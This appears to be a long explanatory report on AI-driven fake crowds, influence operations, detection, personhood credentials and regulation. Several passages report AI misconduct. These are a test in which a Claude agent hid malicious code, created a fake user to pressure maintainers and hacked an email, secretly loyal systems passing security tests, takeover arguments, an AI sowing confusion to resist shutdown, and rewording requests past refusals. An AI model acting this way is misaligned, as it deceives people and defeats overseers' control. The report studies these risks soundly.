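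A large staff also makes secrets hard to keep. Suppose each person who knows about an operation has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 400 people, the chance that somebody exposes it within the year is 98% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). With 80 people the chance is 55%, and with five it is 5%. The real advantage of a small group may be larger, because a leader who needs only five people can pick the most loyal.

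If an operator replaces employees with a commercial AI model, the outside company that runs the model may expose the operation. Using an open-weight model on a private computer avoids that risk.

AI can already do much of the writing, translating, searching and sorting in these projects, but much less of the work that needs judgement, a physical presence or a legal identity. Even so, it can make a project feasible without replacing everyone involved. Suppose a government needs 10,000 analysts to monitor its critics, but only 3,000 suitable people are willing. Once AI can do 70% of the work, those 3,000 are enough, and other people's refusal no longer prevents the monitoring.

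AI models sometimes refuse too, but less reliably than a person with strong convictions, as the Chinese police academy student found by rewording a request. A clerk who refuses an order will remember it and may warn others, but a user can try again with a model by opening a new conversation. However, a refusal that developers train into a model applies to every copy. If rewording the request couldn't get around it, it could restrain a leader more dependably than officials would, since enough of them would need the courage to refuse at the same time.

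A leader with almost no staff still faces outsiders such as judges, journalists, rival politicians and voters. AI weakens one restraint on power, the need for staff, and how dangerous that is depends on how strong the other restraints are.

### Foreign governments and firms for hire

Recruits' moral objections have probably never limited foreign influence operations much. A government can recruit people who share its aims, and a commercial firm can hire people who don't care much about them. The Internet Research Agency, for example, filled hundreds of jobs. AI mainly saves these operators money and gives them skills they lack, such as the Syrian dialect that one Chinese-speaking operator used to approach possible informants.

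AI may increase the number of influence operators more than the power of the largest ones, because the savings matter most to those who couldn't afford an operation before. Russia could already pay for the Internet Research Agency, but a small state or a consultancy with a single client could not have.

This would also make investigations harder. An investigator who found the output of 80 full-time writers could once infer that somebody with a large budget was behind it, which narrowed the list of suspects. That inference no longer works if one person can produce as much.

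Still, the labour argument is a weak guide to how much harm these operators can do, because most known campaigns had enough writers but too few readers.

### Leaders at home

A government acting against its own citizens already has the data, the legal authority and often the audience that a foreign operator lacks. But it has also depended more than foreign operators do on its staff's cooperation, and soldiers and officials may be unwilling to act against their neighbours. Replacing staff with AI systems would remove this restraint, which has limited governments in the past.

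*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how this capability could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. A head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone running an AI project could make its systems secretly loyal to them, so that the systems passed every security test but served that person once the army had adopted them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, hacking and designing weapons until nobody else could resist.

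All three routes depend on AI that is much more capable than today's models, which fell short of the standard for employees in Epoch AI's tests. A coup also needs people to occupy government buildings. For both reasons, a coup run almost entirely by machines looks unlikely next year.

However, a government can misuse power without a coup, and doing so requires less advanced AI, as the surveillance systems in China and Mali show. The consultant in Mali had Claude remove the warrant requirement. If a larger team had done the work, an engineer might have objected or told somebody about it.

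A governing party could also hire a contractor to run fake supporters, without asking civil servants to do anything improper. The operator of the election platform aimed at Malaysia was already looking for customers.

AI companies are a special case because they build the AI systems. The eight-week experiment with hidden instructions suggests that a company is unlikely to gain much power by slanting its chatbot's conversations. A secret loyalty in the agents that write a government's software or run its networks would be more serious, since those agents wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Today, several engineers would probably have to keep quiet about it, but that number could fall as AI does more of the work of building and testing models.

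### AI systems with goals nobody gave them

An operation might also have no human leader. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity simply by outnumbering us.

He starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. On the estimates he uses, whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to pay for more copies. The numbers depend on assumptions from 2022, but the argument holds even if they are far off.

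Karnofsky argues that AI systems wouldn't need bodies because they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises. Those allies could rent property and servers in their own names. He also doubts that competition between companies or countries would protect people, because the AI systems on every side could cooperate with each other.

Each of these allies could go to the police, which restores the original restraint. The AI systems might also report a plot, much as honest agents in Vaid's experiments warned others about cheating. If millions of copies each had a small, independent chance of reporting it, somebody would hear about it almost at once. But copies of one model are likely to behave alike, so they might all report it or all keep silent.

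Karnofsky deliberately sets aside whether AI systems would want to do any of this. His essay therefore supports only the claim that the danger would be great if they did.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

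These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. But one of Christiano's examples is directly relevant to fake crowds. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When human maintainers got in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked a maintainer's email.

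The incident matters because the agent used a false persona to put social pressure on people even though it had no political purpose. An agent working on any task that needs somebody's approval could do the same. The incident was still far from a takeover, since it involved only two fake voices aimed at a few maintainers. The evaluators also supplied the task, so the agent wasn't pursuing a larger aim of its own.

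Christiano also thinks that an AI system resisting control could play people with conflicting aims against each other. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that if a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The system would need to create only enough distrust to delay a decision, without having to convince anyone of a particular claim.

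### Institutions that count voices

Public bodies often ask for written opinions before they decide, and they have tended to treat a large response as a sign that people care, because writing takes effort. At half an hour each, 20,000 letters take 10,000 hours to write. Form letters weakened this signal long ago, but officials can recognise them. AI can word each of the 20,000 letters differently at almost no cost, which makes them harder to recognise as mass-produced.

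The 2017 net neutrality consultation shows how people faked public opinion before language models could write well. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the group hired six companies to solicit comments with rewards such as gift cards, but the companies made up responses and attached real people's names without consent. Arbel reports that one company used personal details from a data breach.

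People working for those companies could have refused or exposed the scheme, but the comments were still submitted. This suggests that needing human workers does not reliably keep a campaign honest. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, so hiring contractors also gave them some distance from it. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, more than three years after the Federal Communications Commission voted for the repeal.

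However, the fakes were crude. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* (Kreps and Kriner, Brookings) points out that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total, which made the manipulation easy to detect.

In a 2020 field experiment, they had tested whether AI could avoid this problem. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. GPT-3, an early language model, produced more letters from these examples. The researchers then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

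Legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often as the students', with an overall gap of two percentage points. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care, but the AI's were about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of the AI's mistakes were obvious, such as an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father. Current models make far fewer such mistakes.

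A reply shows that an office thought the email was worth answering, but not that the legislator gave any weight to the opinion in it or would have voted differently after receiving 500 more emails.

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the district had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which its spokesperson called "an unusually high number". A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

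According to a statement by campaigners who want prosecutors to investigate, agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it (CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026)). The campaigners also say that CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina.

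Three denials show that some of the comments were false, but they don't show how many were. Planning Magazine is more cautious about AI's role, writing that a platform "may have helped generate" the emails. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, but nobody has shown that the comments changed a vote. If most senders did approve their messages, the platform served roughly the same purpose as a campaign's template letter, except that officials couldn't see that the messages came from a common source.

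This kind of fraud also continues without any clear need for AI. According to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a US rule on retirement accounts in August 2026 and found some in the names of dead people. Submitting such comments takes only a list of names and was already possible in 2017.

Petitions are vulnerable in another way, because reaching a set number of signatures often triggers an official response. The British Parliament, for example, considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. An operator could forge names or use AI to persuade real people to sign. An identity check might catch forged names, but people persuaded by AI would pass it. The signatures that chatbots won in the British petition experiments were genuine. Human volunteers also try to persuade people to sign,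 so the objection would be to hiding that the persuader is an AI or who is operating it.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can point to the weak results of real campaigns and of the eight-week chatbot experiment. One explanation is that demand limits propaganda more than supply does. Someone who reads 100 posts a day won't read 1,000 just because the internet contains ten times as many. People also choose much of what they read, so those who read a story that flatters their views will mostly be people who already agree with it. If so, making propaganda cheaper to write leaves more operators competing for the same attention.

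In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader sceptical case, predicting that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations, but participants lost nothing by changing their opinions, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned that tests with such low stakes reveal little about persuading people to do something dangerous. The results therefore don't refute their prediction, although an influence operation can do plenty of harm without asking anybody to act against their interests.

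They also argue that a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm lies in how somebody combines many innocent steps. They conclude that the main protection has to come after the model writes the text, as spam filters and browser warnings do against fraudulent emails. A public agency can likewise write to a sample of commenters and ask whether they sent their comments, which works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

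Defenders can also use AI, including to find coordinated influence operations. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI could weaken defenders while determined attackers train their own models. They cite the history of computer security. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has been available for free for years, but defenders used it on their own systems, where they had better access than attackers, and security improved.

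The comparison between software security and propaganda is imperfect. A programmer can fix a software flaw and protect everyone who installs the fix, but no single fix exists for a persona that people have come to trust. Voters also have no equivalent of a company's security department to protect them.

Institutions do adapt, sometimes quickly. Until September 2026, anyone commenting on [regulations.gov], the US government's website for consultations, could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test in which the two researchers raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants when the true figure was a little over 164,000. The researchers publicised the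 problem in July, and the government removed the option within about two months, though the researchers don't know whether they prompted the change.

US law also protects agencies, because it doesn't require them to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), both former officials who had to read and answer public comments, explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of distinct arguments, so a million copies of one opinion should count for no more than one. But large counts still attract news coverage and may embolden or frighten officials.

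Judging comments by their substance also has a weakness, because a campaign could use AI to submit 5,000 different arguments, each plausible enough that somebody has to read it. Agencies may turn to AI for help, but Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that using AI in rulemaking could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

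Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on opinion polls and public meetings. Both are harder to fake, but polls cost money, and meetings favour people who are free in the evening. Adaptation can also come too late for a particular decision, as it did in 2017.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that governments have done little to make society more resilient and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations, which adopt AI slowly. This removes one of their main reasons for expecting gradual change.

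Their case is strongest against alarm about foreign propaganda. It is much less reassuring about governments and companies that use AI to gain power over people, and the two authors don't claim otherwise. They rank concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding above the catastrophic risks that worry Karnofsky and Christiano.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a takeover by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. They expect companies to test systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones, and to discard any that behave badly. A system that behaved well only while being tested would pass such trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve, whereas Christiano notes that models can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly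 Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that a risk should get low priority because it is speculative. The test with the fake GitHub user makes it harder to dismiss deception by AI agents as purely hypothetical, but it is poor evidence of how often agents deceive people or how far they would go.

### Cheaper voices for people who had none

The need for many workers has held back good causes as well as bad ones. A trade association can pay lawyers to study a 300-page proposal, commission research and answer every clause, but a tenants' group with six members and no budget usually can't. With AI, one member could summarise the proposal, find the clauses that affect the group and draft a reply in a language she doesn't write well.

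Some evidence suggests that people are using AI in this way. Chen (2026) reports in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had increased fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to file them. The article is weak evidence for that cause, since complaints can also rise when banks treat customers worse. If Chen is right, the paperwork had previously deterred many people with a grievance.

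A complaint is still useful when other people find it easier to complain, because the bureau can check whether the bank charged a wrong fee. But more complaints mean more work for the bureau, and some may contain errors that AI introduced.

When an opinion matters because thousands of people share it, AI can undermine it by faking public support for the other side. For example, AI can help tenants write a better letter, but it can also help a landlords' association invent 5,000 tenants who disagree with them. The association could already buy fake supporters for about 50 cents each, so the tenants gain more from AI's help with writing. But they may also lose more, because real supporters were their one advantage over the association. Whether the tenants end up better off probably depends on whether officials can tell real people from invented ones.

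### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that research could settle. Investigators could ask a larger random sample of the 20,000 California commenters whether they had approved their messages. Researchers could measure how officials respond to 50 letters compared with 500, or how often AI agents deceive people without being told to. It would be harder to find out how often leaders have abandoned plans because too few people would carry them out, since such plans leave few records.

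Christiano's 10% estimate is also a factual claim, but no experiment can confirm it in advance. With the same evidence, one person may reasonably estimate 10% and another 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such differences in worldview to persist.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. One is whether a consultation is meant to collect arguments or to show how strongly people feel. AI-written comments do little harm to the first purpose as long as the arguments are good. But a comment that took two seconds to approve is weaker evidence of strong feeling than one that took an evening to write, even when the sender is real and sincere. People also disagree about how to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against harms happening now. Karnofsky writes that if propaganda and similar social harms were the worst AI could do, he would probably still be working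 to help people in low-income countries.

Another conflict of values concerns who should hold power over AI. Keeping the most capable models under tight central control would make it easier to stop a system that had escaped human control, but it would also give a few officials and executives the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. If powerful models were widely available, citizens and rivals would have some means of resisting those few, but propagandists and extortionists would have the same tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread the technology and strengthen society's defences, and they doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work. Someone who shares Christiano's estimate of the danger could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about every case of propaganda so far and still choose central control.

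## Can fake crowds be detected, and can people prove they are human?

Officials who count comments and readers who notice how many people agree both need to know which opinions come from real people. Defenders can search for fake accounts or give real people a way to prove they are human. Searching still catches many fakes, even when AI writes well, but it misses others and can wrongly flag real people. Proof of personhood would make large fake crowds more expensive, with some disadvantage to people who lack official documents or have reason to fear their government.

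### Three places to look

An AI company can see a campaign before anyone else does, because operators often use its model before they publish anything. Anthropic tied the French agency's fake news sites to a single Claude account, and noticed that sites in the network had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

But Anthropic can't always tell who is behind an account. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and software that disguises a user's connection. Anthropic found the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside investigators.

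This first place to look is not available when an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, because no company can read the requests or close the account. As commercial providers get better at catching operators, more of them will probably have reason to switch to open-weight models.

A social media platform can catch a fake account whichever model wrote its posts, because it can see when the account opened, how it connects and what it does alongside other accounts. It usually can't see the operator's planning or activity on rival platforms. It also has mixed incentives, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, as Schroeder and colleagues point out.

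Outside researchers can compare platforms and have no stake in keeping user counts high. But they mostly work with public posts and whatever data the companies agree to share, which rarely includes the sign-up and connection records that would link accounts to each other.

### Why groups of accounts give more away than single posts

A well-written post contains little evidence of who is behind it, and a fake crowd may not need AI-written posts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fake accounts that only repost what real people have written, where a tool that looks for AI-generated text would find nothing. Other accounts have no posts to examine. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use.

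Coordinated groups leave more evidence than single accounts, because unrelated people rarely do the same things. Suppose 1,000 articles about buses are in circulation and two strangers each share ten of them at random. On average, they will have 0.1 articles in common (10 × 10 ÷ 1,000). If two accounts have eight in common, chance is a very poor explanation, even if every article is accurate and both accounts look convincing.

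Real people don't choose articles at random, though. Members of a residents' group read the same newsletter and may all share its links on the same evening. Schroeder and colleagues accept that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from a malicious swarm. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate grassroots activity.

They therefore want platforms to monitor continuously for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and to test their detectors against simulated swarms. They don't think any detector can stop all manipulation, so they aim to make it more expensive and more likely to be discovered. Detectors that pass the simulated tests might still miss real swarms.

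### What platforms catch now

In August 2026, Meta judged that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled influence operations. It had identified the networks it removed by their behaviour, technical traces and connections, which operators struggle to hide completely even with AI. Meta called the defenders' advantage "real, but likely not indefinite", and warned that the next phase may depend less on content quality than on how large operations are and how fast they adapt.

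This is informed evidence from a company with an interest in the answer. It also covers only the networks that Meta caught.

An independent test gave less encouraging results. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga bought fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers from commercial sellers between September and November 2025. The researchers directed this activity at their own non-political posts, identified 30,011 accounts that delivered it, and waited to see what the platforms would remove.

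| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought activity still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |

The average removal rate was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, so the platforms didn't necessarily remove half of the 30,011 accounts. Leaving out VKontakte, a Russian network, lowers the average to about 43%. Removing an account also doesn't always remove the fake activity it produced, since most of that activity on VKontakte stayed up after the accounts were gone.

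Manipulation also remained cheap. For about €250, the researchers got 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments on advertisements they had placed. TikTok removed fake activity from posts the researchers reported, but similar activity stayed on posts they hadn't reported. This suggests that the company could recognise fake activity but wasn't routinely looking for it.

The two findings are compatible because Meta was describing covert networks its investigators had pursued, while the Riga team bought ordinary commercial bots, which may get less attention when they promote something harmless. Still, Instagram left 78% of these fairly crude accounts in place for five weeks, so Meta's success against the networks it found is not a good guide to how many fakes remain. The test didn't include an adaptive AI swarm, which might be harder to catch.

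Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reach much the same conclusion as Meta about detection methods. They recommend looking at timing, relationships between accounts and whole conversations, because each comment from a bot that joins a real discussion can look normal on its own.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, are fake. A detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real users. It will flag 95,000 fakes and 999,000 real people, so only about 9% of its flags will be right (95,000 ÷ 1,094,000). Most of the flags are wrong, even though the detector is good, because real users outnumber fakes by 999 to one.

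The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that Meta has estimated that about 4% of its monthly active users are false accounts. At that rate, the same detector would be right about 80% of the time. But many false accounts presumably belong to spammers and fraudsters, so a detector that looks only for political swarms may be closer to the first case.

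A second check can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both checks would flag 90,250 fakes and 9,990 real people, so about 90% of those flagged twice would be fake. In practice, the mistakes would often be related. For example, a residents' group that organises a burst of posts before a council meeting really is coordinated, so it may look coordinated on every test.

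A platform that deleted every account flagged by the first check would remove more than ten real users for each fake one. Schroeder and colleagues propose a milder response, optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts and let users hide them. They acknowledge that a swarm could abuse the system by falsely reporting its opponents. A platform could also ask the owners of flagged accounts to prove they are human. If the proof were easy to give, this would harm wrongly flagged people much less than deleting their accounts.

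### How a personhood credential works

Websites have long asked visitors to solve puzzles called CAPTCHAs, but these no longer separate people from machines. Porcelli cites a program that solves every challenge in one common type of CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. Online passport and face checks are stricter, but AI can fake the images, and honest users have to reveal who they are.

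A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real person, without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, using evidence that depends on a real-world check, such as a passport.
2. The issuer makes sure that it hasn't already given this person a credential, and then puts one on the person's phone.
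3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym that is specific to that person and that site. If the person tries to open a second account there, the site sees the same pseudonym and can refuse.
5. The credential expires, or the issuer checks its owner again from time to time, so that a thief can't use it forever.

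Another website would receive a different pseudonym, so the two sites couldn't use the credential to link their records, even with the issuer's help. In 2024, Adler and colleagues argued that AI could neither pass as a person offline nor forge advanced cryptography, and the design relies on both limits.

They recommend several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential, so that nobody depends on a single institution. The drawback is that one person could then open several accounts. If a site accepted five issuers, the consultancy in the bus fare example would need at least 200 willing people to run its 1,000 personas, whereas now it needs none.

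The credential doesn't show whether a post is true or who wrote it, since its owner could let an AI write everything. The credential limits how many people one operator can pretend to be, which weakens a fake crowd but does nothing about a single persuasive account.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. World, a private project that scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. EU countries are due to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and Porcelli proposes using it to obtain anonymous tokens. A person would show the wallet to one issuer, which would sign a limited number of tokens without being able to see them, like stamping sealed envelopes. The person's browser would then give a token to each website that asked for one.

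Porcelli's design couldn't yet enforce its limit on each person, because current plans for the wallet let someone create several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym could collect its own supply of tokens.

### Who might be excluded, watched or controlled

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. The European system would also exclude people outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device. A website could make the credential optional, but readers might then take anyone who didn't use it less seriously.

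Surveillance is a harder objection to answer, because the mathematics protects only part of what people do. In Porcelli's design, a government that ran the issuer, or obtained its records, could learn who holds tokens and how often they collect more. It couldn't use the tokens to learn which sites those people visited, but internet addresses could still link a person's visits. Biometric systems also raise worries about who can access the raw data. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design for re-checking users in which face-matching software in a protected part of a cloud server would have access to raw biometric data. World's separate face check runs on the user's phone.

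People may also stay silent if they merely suspect that someone can identify them. A dissident would have to trust a cryptographic guarantee that she probably can't check herself.

Issuers would gain power even if they never spied on anyone. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that an issuer could create fraudulent ones for its own use. A governing party could therefore give its fake supporters official proof that they were human. This is serious because the governments most likely to abuse AI against their own citizens may also be the ones issuing the credentials. Having several issuers helps only if websites accept credentials from some that the government doesn't control.

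Under Porcelli's design, a person whose identity the state had revoked could keep using existing tokens until they expired. This would delay exclusion but not prevent it. Someone would also have to decide which issuers websites should trust and how quickly to remove a dishonest one, which Porcelli leaves open.

Private issuers have interests of their own. Adler and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disclose that its head, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that led World's early development. Their paper doesn't endorse World.

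### Rented and stolen credentials

An operator who can't forge a credential can borrow or rent one. *zk-X509* (2026) states that no cryptographic mechanism can stop a willing owner from letting someone else use a credential. A rented credential also looks the same to a website as one used with permission for ordinary tasks, such as an AI assistant reading the news for its user.

This has already happened on Idena, a system that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that by May 2022 just 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts. In most of the hidden groups, organisers at best paid participants for access to their keys.

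Credentials could still make fake crowds much more expensive. Porcelli cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, 1,000 would cost $25,000. The Riga researchers found Instagram accounts on sale for about €8 per 1,000.

That difference would deter a small firm more than a government or a funder as rich as the one behind the Internet Research Agency. Renting from 1,000 people would also bring back some of the risk that someone will reveal the operation. But the supporters in a "cyborg propaganda" campaign, who publish AI-written posts from their own accounts, would pass every check without renting anything.

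### Identifiers for AI agents

Honest AI agents need a way to identify themselves too, especially if websites start asking visitors to prove they are human. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted its actions. Adler and colleagues suggest a more private version, in which a personhood credential shows that the agent acts for a real person without naming that person.

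An identifier could also help investigators after something has gone wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent may split a harmful task among other agents it creates, and that an identifier could link their activity to the original agent. A platform could then act against the whole group. But attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

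Businesses are adopting parts of this idea because agents now spend money. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes payment systems from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. Google's system records the user's authorisation for a purchase, and Visa's lets shops authenticate an agent.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that no standard yet covers the full period from when an agent receives an identity to when it loses it. They explain that agents are harder to identify than people because someone can copy a model and run many instances at once. The same model can also respond differently to the same request, so a credential that identifies an agent doesn't establish how it will behave.

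Agent identifiers do little against a malicious swarm unless websites require them, because the swarm's agents will claim to be people. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an identifier would have exposed the fake GitHub user only if every account had to have either an agent identifier or a proof of personhood. Such a rule would work best where people already expect checks, such as for petitions and payments, and would be much more intrusive on an open forum.

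### An observatory and the data it would need

AI companies, platforms and researchers each see part of a campaign, so Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to combine their evidence. Universities, charities and international institutions would form a network, agree on common standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. They would use narrowly defined data that protected users' privacy, along with information from journalists and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate serious cases that crossed borders.

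Regulators could use the observatory's findings, but the observatory itself wouldn't punish anyone. This separation seems sensible, since a body that could order posts removed would quickly become a political target. The observatory might also settle some disputes about whether a crowd is real, which neither the accused campaign nor its opponents can credibly do.

Such a network would depend on access to platform data, which has become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, the following year. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the problem. In September 2026, the taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce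 publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes two routes to this data. One covers public data, and the other lets researchers vetted by a regulator request private records, such as what users saw and what moderators did. These records could help show whether real people ever encountered a fake crowd.

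To use the second route, researchers must belong to a research institution, study risks that the law covers, protect the data and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission (2025). These conditions protect users but may exclude journalists and independent investigators, who have exposed some of the publicly documented operations.

Only 49 researchers had used the vetted route by May 2026, according to MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026). That month the European Commission was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

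DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) recounts a research group's own request for TikTok data. Ireland's regulator took about 80 working days to reject the application, which failed on five of seven criteria. For instance, the group hadn't sufficiently shown that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. One rejection doesn't show how most applicants fare, but the wait of nearly four months was longer than many election campaigns.

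## What do laws and company policies require, and what else is proposed?

Detectors and credentials only help if somebody has a reason to use them, and that reason often has to come from a law or company policy. In the bus fare example, rules could require the AI company to check how persuasive its model is before selling it to the consultancy. They could also forbid the consultancy to impersonate residents, make the platform deal with the 1,000 accounts, or require disclosure of who is paying. Rules of each kind exist in Europe or the United States, but few are aimed directly at fake crowds.

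### Rules about what a model can do

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign up to the part on the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, singles out long conversations and influence that people can't detect.

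Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify the model's risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, which binds these companies whether they sign or not. The European Commission (2026) announced that it would be able to enforce the Act from 2 August 2026.

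The code addresses coordination only indirectly. Its list of possible sources of risk includes collusion between AI systems and the ease of running many copies of a model, but it doesn't treat a fake crowd as a risk in itself. The code also emphasises personalised messages, although personalisation added less than half a point to persuasion in the British experiments.

A larger gap is that these duties cover only the biggest models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to be affected. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that became about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o after extra training, is far below that line. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text, and this model has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15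 trillion fragments:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about 7% of the threshold. The experts wanted the Commission to consider raising it so that it would still cover only the most advanced models. A higher threshold makes sense for risks that only those models pose, but persuasion depends less on a model's size than on its training and instructions.

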